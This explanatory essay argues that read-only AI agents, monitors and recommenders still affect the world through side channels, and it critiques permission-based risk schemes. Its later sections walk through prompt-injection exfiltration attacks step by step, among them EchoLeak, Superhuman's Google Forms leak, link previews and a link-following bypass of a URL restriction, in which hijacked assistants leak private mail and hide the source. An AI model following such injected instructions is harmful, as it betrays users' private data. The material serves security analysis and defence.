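# Why observe-only and read-only AI systems still cause harm through unintended channels

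## What observe-only and read-only systems are, and where they touch the world

A read-only AI system is allowed to retrieve data but not to create, change or delete it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it can read an employee's Gmail and browse the web. The employee asks the agent only to summarise the day's messages, but one of them contains an outsider's instructions in type too small or too pale for a person to notice. The agent follows those instructions and passes private mail to the outsider through the web pages it requests.

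OpenAI patched the flaw after the disclosure, according to *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public log of AI incidents. Everyday advice about such assistants tends to focus on the danger of letting them act. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) tells Engadget readers not to give Anthropic's assistant too much power, because letting it send mail without approval could cause problems. This advice is sensible but incomplete, and a reader could easily conclude from it that an assistant that never sends mail is safe.

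A passive system is an AI system whose role is to observe, read, report, predict or rank, and not to act. Four kinds matter most. Tool-using agents are language models that call on other software to do a job, and the read-only ones have permission to do things like search a mailbox or query a database. Observe-only robots have the task of sensing an environment without acting on it, as when a drone films a bridge to look for cracks. Monitors, which are also called observe-only, watch a stream of data, such as a patient's pulse or a bank's payments, and produce an alarm or a score. Recommenders rank items, such as posts in a feed or candidates for a job, and leave the choice to somebody else.

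All four can still change things. A side-effect channel is a path by which a passive system changes something even though nobody intended its permitted actions to change anything.

### No permission, no means, no effect

People who call a system passive may mean that it has no permission to write, no means to act, or no effect. Permission is an entry in a table that software consults, and an administrator can check it in a minute. The means to act are equipment and connections, such as motors, a trading account, or an outgoing mail server. Knowing that a system has no effect requires knowing about everything at the other end of its connections, including the people.

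A system without permission to write can still have effects. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a program that is allowed to read certain files but not to write to any. Some operating systems lock a file while a program is reading it, so that nothing else can change it partway through. A second program can therefore detect whether the first has the file open by trying to write to it. The first program can then send bits by opening the file for one and closing it for zero, with two more files used as clocks to show when each program has finished with a bit. It can send any amount of data this way using only permitted reads.

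A system that lacks the means to act can still affect the world through people who follow its advice. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes a financial adviser that can only recommend trades from one that executes them. The difference is real, but if the first adviser tells fifty thousand clients at once to sell the same thinly traded share, their sales can push the price down, even though the system has no brokerage account and no way to get one. The paper defines an observation-only agent as one that cannot affect its environment at all, so the efficacy score of zero it gives such agents is true by definition and leaves open which real systems qualify.

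### Noninterference

For a passive system to be safe because it is passive, it would need something close to noninterference, a property Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users, which may be people or programs, does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

The formal version treats the system as a machine that is always in some state. A user issues a command and the machine moves to another state; in each state every user sees some output, such as the contents of a screen. Let *w* be a history, meaning a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Let view(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has run through *w* from its starting state, and let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same history with every command from group *G* struck out. Then *G* does not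 interfere with group *H* if

view(*w*, *u*) = view(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*)  for every history *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

The word "purge" comes from Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, which also describes the test as an experiment. The observer issues a command and looks at the result to find out whether the struck-out actions took place. The property fails if any experiment on any history reveals that they did.

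In the email example, the agent is in *G* and the attacker is in *H*. In one history, the attacker sends the message, the agent reads the inbox and requests a web page, and the attacker checks the log of the server that hosts the page. Without the agent's steps, the attacker would find an empty log. Because the attacker's view differs between the two histories, the agent interferes with the attacker, regardless of the agent's permissions.

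This is a very demanding property. Nobody could read the summaries of an assistant that interfered with nobody, so any useful passive system has to interfere with at least its own user. A more realistic demand is that it should influence other people only through that user. The 1982 definition cannot express this. As Rushby explains, if *A* may affect *B* and *B* may affect *C* but *A* may not affect *C*, the original definition rules out any influence of *A* on *C*, even through *B*. Haigh and Young fixed this by striking out only those actions of *A* that no action of *B* follows. Under their version, a hospital monitor that reports only to a nurse can pass even though it affects the patient, because it does so through the nurse.

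A system can also violate noninterference without causing harm. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give an example in which one user combines a message with another user's random string before it goes to an observer without clearance. The output depends on the message, so noninterference fails, but it looks like noise and the observer learns nothing from it. Noninterference is therefore too strict to define safety, but it is useful for spelling out what people assume when they infer safety from passivity.

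Goguen and Meseguer's model also treats the machine's outputs as everything users learn from the system. They remarked that users presumably learn things in other ways too, but left those ways out. Although they defined "system" broadly enough to include manual procedures and mixtures of people and computers, a proof covers only the outputs that somebody thought to model. If a passer-by notices a camera and crosses the street, the proof accounts for that effect only if the modeller included it.

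### When permissions are enough

Permissions restrict which operations a system may request, whereas noninterference restricts its effects. Rushby worked out conditions under which permissions guarantee noninterference, and these conditions show where the argument that read-only systems have no effects goes wrong.

Rushby's theorem applies to a machine in which every storage location has a name and each party has two lists, one of the locations it may observe and one of those it may alter. Under the theorem, these permissions let one party interfere with another only if the first can alter a location that the second can observe. A read-only party has an empty "alter" list, so it interferes with nobody, provided the other parties' lists are correct.

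This argument for read-only systems is valid, but it rests on three assumptions about the software that enforces the lists. First, the value an action returns must depend only on locations the party may observe. Second, if the action changes a location, the new value must also depend only on locations the party may observe. Third, an action may change a location only if it is on the party's "alter" list.

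Real systems break this last assumption all the time. Opening a file sets a lock. A web request adds a line to a log, a database query pushes somebody else's data out of fast memory, and a call to a paid service adds to a bill. In each case, a party with no permission to change anything has caused a value somewhere in the machine to change. Designers leave such values off the lists because they do not think of them as data.

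### Reading as the dangerous operation

Knowing that a program could only read data would have done little to reassure the people who secured military computers in the 1970s. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the research organisation MITRE, defined a security compromise as "unauthorized access to information". By that definition, the harm is complete once an unauthorized program has read the file.

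The Bell–LaPadula model gives each program a clearance and each file a classification. Its two main rules are summarized in course slides from Portland State University (2008) as "no read up" and "no write down". A program may read only files at or below its own clearance, and it may not read at one level while writing to a lower one, because it could then copy secrets to a place where anyone can read them. The limit on writing is meant to prevent such leaks, and keeping files intact is a separate problem.

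By this standard the email agent's set-up was wrong from the start, because the agent could both read private mail and contact strangers' web servers. In Bell–LaPadula terms, a web request is a write to a lower level, even though its purpose is to fetch a page, because it also gives whoever runs the server a web address that the sender chose. Rushby noted that, more generally, the model never specifies what "observe" and "alter" mean, so an implementation can follow the rules as written and still defeat their purpose.

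Proving that a system follows its permission rules doesn't show that the rules prevent harm. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the second rule so that programs could copy secret material into unclassified files (his example was the *Washington Post*). The model's central theorem still held, because it establishes only that a system that starts out obeying its rules, and never takes a step that breaks them, goes on obeying them.

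A system with sensible rules and a correct proof can still leak information. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE about an experimental secure kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. Its designer then explained how a program with high clearance could signal to one with low clearance by using up the disk quota, since the second program could tell when the space had run out. Such leaks are often slow, and American government guidance once treated 100 bits per second as a high rate. But secrets can be short. At one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key can leak in under nine minutes.

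Millen also lists the steps needed to exploit such a leak. An attacker had to plant a hostile program inside the system, have it find the sensitive data, encode them and send them out over a long period, and keep a receiver running throughout. The amount of work was a fair reason to doubt that many people would bother. A language model with access to a mailbox makes several of these steps much easier. The attacker can replace the planted program with an email containing a prompt injection (text that a model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user), and the model is already good at finding things in the inbox.

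### Five points of contact

Lampson listed ways for a program to leak data even after the operating system had blocked all unauthorised access. It could store what it had read and pass it on later, hide information in the bill for its use, or vary its load on the machine in a way another program could detect. The list for AI systems has to be longer, because some of them have physical bodies, people see the output of many of them, and leaks are only one kind of harm. A passive system touches the world in five places.

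To request data, an observe-only or read-only system has to send something out, such as a search query, a web request or a radar pulse, and whoever receives it can learn from it or respond to it.

An observe-only or read-only system uses resources that it shares with others. Processor time, bandwidth, file locks and money are all limited, so answering a query may delay more urgent work on the same machine.

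An observe-only system keeps recordings of what it observed, along with anything it inferred from them. Somebody can later steal these records or use them in ways their subjects never agreed to, and people who know the records exist may behave differently.

An observe-only system with a body is still physically present. A drone sent only to look has weight, makes noise, and takes up airspace that a rescue helicopter may need, just as a drone sent to lift something does.

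Finally, the system reports to others, who act on its reports or adapt to them. A doctor responds to an alarm, a trader to a forecast, and an officer to a missile warning, while people who make videos learn which videos rank well and make more like them. Apart from its record of what people clicked, this is nearly all the contact a recommender has with the world. Better engineering can reduce the other four contacts a good deal, but it can't eliminate this one without removing the reason for having the system. Protection here therefore depends largely on how people and programs use the system's output.

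## How risk classifications score passive systems

Risk classifications for AI systems are usually based on either permissions or capabilities. A permission-based classification rates a system by the actions it has the permission or equipment to take, so a passive system gets a lower risk rating. A capability-based classification rates a system by its dangerous knowledge and skill, so being passive doesn't lower its rating. For example, if a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, removing its ability to send email doesn't make the explanation any safer.

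The safety frameworks of frontier laboratories mostly classify risk by capability, as does the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers who follow the code must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU's main AI law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

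A capability test matters little for a camera drone or a feed-ranking algorithm, since neither needs dangerous knowledge to cause harm. Their low ratings come from schemes that rate systems by their permissions.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, the most explicit of this kind, scores an agent's efficacy from E.0 to E.5. They define efficacy as the agent's ability to interact with its environment and have a causal impact on it. The score combines how much the agent can affect its environment with how much that environment matters. A simulated environment, such as a game, has firm boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, while in a physical environment it acts on objects directly.

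| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure at E.5. They give observation-only agents a zero in every environment, on the grounds that these systems cannot exert direct causal influence. An observer in a video game therefore gets the same score as an observer in an operating theatre.

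The word "direct" is a problem because agents in the mediated row have, by definition, no direct influence on the outside world, yet their scores go up to E.4. A lack of direct influence therefore can't be enough for an E.0; the agent must have no influence at all. The financial adviser that only recommends trades does have influence, so it belongs in the mediated row at E.2 or above.

So the matrix can handle advice if the assessor picks the right column. An assessor who classifies the adviser by its permissions will see that it cannot trade and put it under "observation only", where nothing about its environment can raise the score.

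Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that their scores are heuristics to apply in advance, and that evaluating a particular system requires a more precise understanding of how it can influence the world. They also suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions. The caveat answers much of the objection. But an organisation with hundreds of systems would use such scores to decide which to examine more closely, and would probably begin by setting aside the systems that scored zero.

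### Empowerment

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that one could measure an agent's control by its empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S′* is what its sensors register afterwards, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that it picks action *a*. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S′*) equals *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*S′*), the uncertainty about the action before seeing *S′* minus the uncertainty after, measured in bits. The formula takes the maximum over all possible *p*(*a*) because empowerment concerns what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

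Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with constrained agents below 0.33 and comprehensive agents at 0.67 or above. Empowerment measured in bits can exceed 1, so this scale needs a conversion, which they do not give. They write that empowerment approaches zero for observation-only agents because such agents cannot modify their environment.

A camera bolted to a wall has zero empowerment because it has only one action, so there is no uncertainty about what it will do. Suppose instead that a motor can point the camera in eight directions, each with a different view. Anyone who sees the picture can tell which way the camera is pointing, so *H*(*A*|*S′*) is zero. The maximum of *H*(*A*) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, when the camera points in all eight directions equally often. Its empowerment is therefore 3 bits, although it has changed nothing in the scene. By the same calculation,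 an agent that can open any one of 1,024 different documents has an empowerment of 10 bits. If turning a camera counted as modifying the environment, very few robots or software agents would be observation-only.

Empowerment can also greatly understate an agent's effects. Suppose the email agent in Radware's attack finds a 512-bit encryption key and includes it in the address of a web page it requests. The attacker's server records the address and returns the same blank page for every address. Since *S′* is the same for every action, *I*(*A*; *S′*) is zero, but the attacker has received 512 bits. Effects count towards empowerment only if the agent's own sensors detect them. A recommender that receives data on which videos people click would score well above zero, while a forecasting system that receives no market data after publishing a prediction would score zero, even if its prediction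 started a bank run.

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to measure control from the agent's own point of view, so none of this is a defect in it. To measure side effects, one could replace *S′* with *O*, what some other person or program observes, and compute the maximum of *I*(*A*; *O*). The result is zero if the agent does not interfere with that party in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, and 512 bits in the email attack. As with noninterference, somebody first has to think of using the attacker's server log as *O*.

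### Labels on tools

Developers of tool-using agents tend to rate risk one tool at a time. OpenAI's guide to building agents, for example, rates tools partly by whether they have read or write access. The most widely used risk labels may be the tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. An MCP server offers tools, and a client, the application running the model, calls them. Since March 2025, a server's supplier has been able to attach four optional annotations to each tool. A March 2026 post by the maintainers on the MCP blog gives each annotation's default and an example of what a client might do when the annotation is true.

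| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Example of client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy things as well as add them | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

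The defaults are cautious. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that it can write, destroy and reach the outside world.

Even accurate labels can let private data leak. A tool that fetches web pages doesn't modify them, so an honest supplier would mark it as read-only and open-world. A client that follows the examples in the table would send the request without a confirmation dialog, then inspect the response. By then, the stranger's server has already received the web address and any private data in it. A more careful client could use openWorldHint to hold the request back, but a client that relies on readOnlyHint alone will send it.

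The maintainers acknowledge that these hints have limits. Annotations don't help a model resist prompt injection. A dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the standard requires clients to distrust annotations unless they have another reason to trust the server. Annotations also don't enforce anything, so the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing (running the software in isolation) for anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration. A label on one tool also can't show the risks of combining that tool with others.

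Estimates of how common the annotations are vary, mostly because the studies sampled different servers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found at least one annotation on 74% of tools in a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found annotations on 41% of 2,766 tools, with 72 servers annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18%.

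Suppliers had declared at least half the tools in the census read-only. On 52.8% of all tools, they had set readOnlyHint to true and also filled in destructiveHint, which is meaningless for a read-only tool. One large publisher accounts for much of this, and without it the share of tools with both settings drops to 26%. Only 3.1% of tools were labelled destructive. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so the census does not show how many of the labels are true.

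Labels can also reflect consequences. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into pure (computing a result from the inputs alone), read, write and destructive. They class sending an email as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. They don't apply this reasoning to read tools. Their only rule for those is not to repeat a call unless something has changed since the last one, which saves effort but has nothing to do with safety. Yet a web request made to read a page can carry private data to a stranger, which is just as hard to undo.

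### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class because it has a use on a list called Annex III, which covers eight areas, among them employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

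- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

One example of a narrow procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields, is turning unstructured data into structured data. An example of pattern detection is software that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern. A system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their work performance or reliability, can never use the exemption.

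Many passive systems would fail this test, because the exemption depends on staying out of decisions, and a system with no permission to write can still influence them heavily. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory. Software that scores job applicants would therefore stay high-risk even if a manager made every hiring decision. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by splitting such a system into modules that each look harmless. The Commission would treat the modules as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it applies the same principle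 to agents that work together.

The Act is less good at catching effects that don't pass through a decision. Suppose an immigration office uses software that turns asylum applications into structured data and checks the spelling of names by searching the web. The searches could reveal to outsiders who has applied. The software might well qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, because none of the four conditions in Article 6(3) concerns what a system connects to or who can see its requests. Data protection law would still apply.

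Systems with no use listed in Annex III don't reach this test. They probably include assistants sold only for summarising ordinary office mail and most social media feeds, though the EU puts separate duties on the largest platforms. General-purpose assistants are harder to place. In the general part of its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes to treat them as high-risk unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and warn that some with a significant impact may fall outside its main obligations.

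AI can also be classed as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The consequences of failure matter more under this rule. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A monitor that only sounds an alarm could therefore count as a safety component, and it would be high-risk if the product also needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

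As of December 2026, none of these high-risk rules apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were delayed. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the four conditions. A provider that relies on them must still document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in a public database, though the form is now simpler. The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

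### Software that advises clinicians in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that only advises clinicians from the legal definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not process or analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published studies. It must be intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional. And that professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

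Being passive is not enough to meet these criteria. A program that reads a heart trace and displays a warning is a device because it analyses a signal, even though it cannot touch the patient. A program that suggests several drugs from a patient's notes and explains its reasons to a doctor may escape regulation. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* also advises companies to expect oversight if their software issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. The rule thus depends on how well the recipient can check the advice, which neither the efficacy matrix nor readOnlyHint reflects.

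In January 2026, the FDA loosened its position on software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance had treated such software as a device, but the new version drops that language. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" still doesn't qualify for the exclusion from the device definition. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this combination as a bit confusing. The change removes a small safeguard, because a list reminds doctors that there are alternatives.

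The FDA issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Most of the earlier policy remains in place, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that a further revision replaced the 6 January version on 29 January, but the FDA's page dates the guidance only to January 2026.

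### The case for rating systems by permission

Permission-based schemes take little time to apply. In Kovalenko and Redchych's system, a developer labels a tool by choosing one of four effects, stating whether repeating a call is safe, and listing what the tool reads and writes. Tracing every consequence of a tool would take far longer, and few developers would do it for something as simple as a weather lookup.

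The labels also make auditing easier. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a program that replays an agent's recorded calls and checks them against the labels, without needing a person or another model to judge them. In one set of test tasks, it caught 94 instances of a small language model deleting things or sending messages without the user's confirmation. Showing the model the labels did little to make it ask for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools, so having the surrounding software act on the labels seems wiser.

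Proportionality is probably the best argument for scoring read-only systems as lower risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to avoid both burdening low-impact systems and under-protecting against high-impact ones. An agent may read hundreds of files during a task, and a user who had to approve each one would soon approve them all without looking. Removing write access also prevents real harm. A read-only version of the model that Kovalenko and Redchych tested could not have made any of those 94 deletions and messages.

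These are good reasons to rate an agent that can delete files as riskier than one that can only read them, but not to treat the read-only agent's risk as zero. A search tool gets one label for all its uses, but a search for tomorrow's weather and a search that contains a patient's name and diagnosis carry very different risks. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at what the agent is about to send.

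## How a read-only agent sends data out through its requests

To fetch a web page, an agent has to send the page's address to a server. The domain in the address determines which server receives the request. That server interprets the rest of the address, which can contain almost any text, such as a search term, an order number or a paragraph from somebody's email. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly store requested addresses in their logs and visitor statistics, so the attacker in the earlier email example only had to check a server log.

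Web software distinguishes GET requests, which retrieve something, from POST requests, which submit something, and a read-only agent normally makes only GET requests. But every GET request contains an address, and an agent that chooses the address also chooses what the server receives. This is true whatever page the server returns, even if it returns none, and stopping the agent from submitting forms doesn't prevent it. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb blames such leaks on designers who check a request's method but not which way information flows.

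Language models sometimes copy private information, such as the medical details of a user's colleague, into a web address because an email from a stranger suggested it. Few people would do this, though their browsers also send web addresses to strangers all day.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A model receives the user's question, the developer's rules and whatever the agent has fetched as one sequence of text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source, so a model may follow an instruction in a fetched page as readily as one the user typed. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but language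 models receive both as ordinary language and have no equally dependable way to separate them.

Early injections could be as crude as a command added to a Wikipedia article. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares newer ones to the tricks fraudsters play on employees. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant had authority to pass on an employee's details. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for research on a related subject in the day's emails. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss messages like this, because detecting them requires knowing whether the meeting took place and who had authorised what.

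To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a system with all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant connected to an email inbox has the first two, because the inbox contains private messages and anyone can send to it. Its safety then depends on having no way to send data out. A read-only assistant still has one if it can load web pages or images, because its requests can carry data.

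An agent that can both search a mailbox and fetch web pages can carry text from one to the other. This risk comes from combining the tools, so a label on either one can't show it.

OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. A 5% chance of success is low for one email, but an attacker can send a hundred differently worded ones.

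### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it step by step. Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could open, but it could not send email.

The attack began with an outsider's email to the employee. It read like ordinary business instructions to a human, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question, perhaps about the state of a project. Copilot then searched for relevant material and put the outsider's email into the same prompt as the company's internal documents. It followed the instructions in the email, picking out sensitive details and writing them into the address of an image in its answer.

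Copilot had an output filter that removed links to outside websites. It recognised links written the usual way in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It missed an alternative form that lists the address separately at the bottom, so it left the image's address in place.

The employee did not have to click anything, because chat windows load images automatically. As soon as the answer appeared, the employee's software tried to fetch the picture by requesting its address, which contained the stolen details. Another safeguard, a content security policy, listed the domains from which the page could load things. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service for generating previews was, and it would fetch any address it was given. The employee's software called the Teams service, which called the attacker's server.

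The employee would have seen something like a broken image. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so nothing in the answer pointed to the outsider.

Copilot only read some documents and wrote an answer, as its permissions allowed. The chat window and the Teams service made the requests that carried the data out. To find this leak, someone auditing Copilot's permissions would also have had to check what the chat window does with an answer, and then what the Teams service does with an address.

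Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the alternative notation from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. This second change removes one part of the trifecta, but an assistant that ignores outside mail can't summarise customer complaints sent that way.

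Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from an AI product in real use. This seems inconsistent with earlier reports. Security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on Embrace The Red, that he reported a no-click leak through images in ChatGPT in early 2023. Bing Chat had the same problem, which Microsoft fixed that May. Willison lists fourteen such findings between April 2023 and February 2025. Like EchoLeak, these were mostly demonstrations by researchers, so they show what attackers could do but provide little evidence of how often they do it.

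### Link previews

Similarly, when somebody posts a link in a messaging app, the app often fetches the page to show its title and a thumbnail. This is the same kind of request that a click would send, according to *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* by PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for security flaws. If an agent hijacked by prompt injection replies to its user with a link that contains private data, the app's request sends that data to the linked site as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, was vulnerable to this in its default Telegram set-up. Turning off previews in OpenClaw's settings file stops the leak. Willison (2024) described the same risk in Slack, where developers can turn off previews for the messages their software posts.

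The fix is easy, but somebody has to know it's needed. The agent's developer may never think about link previews, and the messaging app's developer added them long before language models posted links.

Asking the user for approval can come too late for the same reason. PromptArmor found that when Notion's AI proposed an edit containing an image, the browser requested the image before the user had decided whether to accept the edit. The request carried salary expectations and notes on job candidates. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Willison notes in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* that those emails could contain external images, which sent data out when the user opened the message. The data could include download links that let the attacker fetch whole files.

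### Superhuman and the form that accepts GET requests

In the Superhuman case, the destination was Google Forms, a questionnaire tool that most people trust. Superhuman makes an email program with an AI assistant, and its content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which Google Forms uses. Google Forms lets the maker of a form put answers into a web address, so that requesting the address submits the form.

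PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one of the messages contained a prompt injection. The assistant put the contents of other emails into the URL of the attacker's Google Form and presented that URL as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, Google stored the emails as a response to the form. The user never had to open the malicious message. In one test, a single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

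A request to retrieve a picture had created a record on somebody else's server. The distinction between GET and POST is a convention that the receiving server may ignore, so an agent restricted to retrieval can still change things on a server that does.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday, released a first fix the next day, and kept patching related products until 11 January 2026. An attacker could exploit one of the related problems without a Google form, because the assistant's web search could open any address, including one on the attacker's own server. PromptArmor's later *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes the form trick working on OpenAI's Codex, again through an image and a request to sort through email.

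### Why lists of trusted domains leak

EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack both got past a list of allowed domains. Such lists depend on requests to reputable domains reaching reputable parties. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking the first domain does little to establish where a request ends up. Tenable (2025) found a working example in ChatGPT, whose address check always allowed bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward to indexed sites, so an attacker with an indexed site could use one of those links to get past the check.

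Lists of allowed domains also go out of date. Salesforce's policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it and collected customer data from their own server's logs. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service built to record incoming requests. Willison's collection includes both cases.

A very short list of carefully checked domains would avoid most of these problems. It is probably the right choice for an agent that only needs a company's own documentation, but it doesn't suit a general research assistant. OpenAI also worries that strict lists would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

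### Leaking by choosing among links

Instead of judging domains, a developer can forbid the agent to compose addresses. The web-fetching tool that Anthropic released for Claude in September 2025 could open an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message, in search results or in a page Claude had fetched earlier. An instruction to append private data to an address would fail however persuasive it was, because the software around the model enforced the rule.

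In July 2026, Ayush Paul published a way around this rule. Paul built a website whose pages listed links for the letters of the alphabet, each leading to another page with a similar list. The site pretended this was a login procedure and got Claude to spell out what it remembered about its user by following one link after another. The site had supplied every address, so the rule allowed each step. Paul's server recorded which links Claude followed and in what order.

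As with the camera that can point in eight directions, a choice among *m* links carries at most log₂ *m* bits, and *n* choices in a row carry at most *n* log₂ *m*. With 26 links, one choice carries up to about 4.7 bits and ten choices carry up to about 47, enough to spell any ten-letter name. Paul's site had 27 links per page because it included a hyphen. dyb estimates that the user's name, employer and home city took about 30 choices at 4.75 bits each, or roughly 143 bits. The user had never stated the city, but Claude had worked it out from the name of a school hackathon.

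The table shows results from the same formula for other numbers of links. For each, it lists the fewest choices needed to spell any ten-letter name and to send a 512-bit encryption key.

| Links per page | Bits per choice | Choices for any ten-letter name | Choices for a 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 48 | 512 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 10 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5 | 52 |

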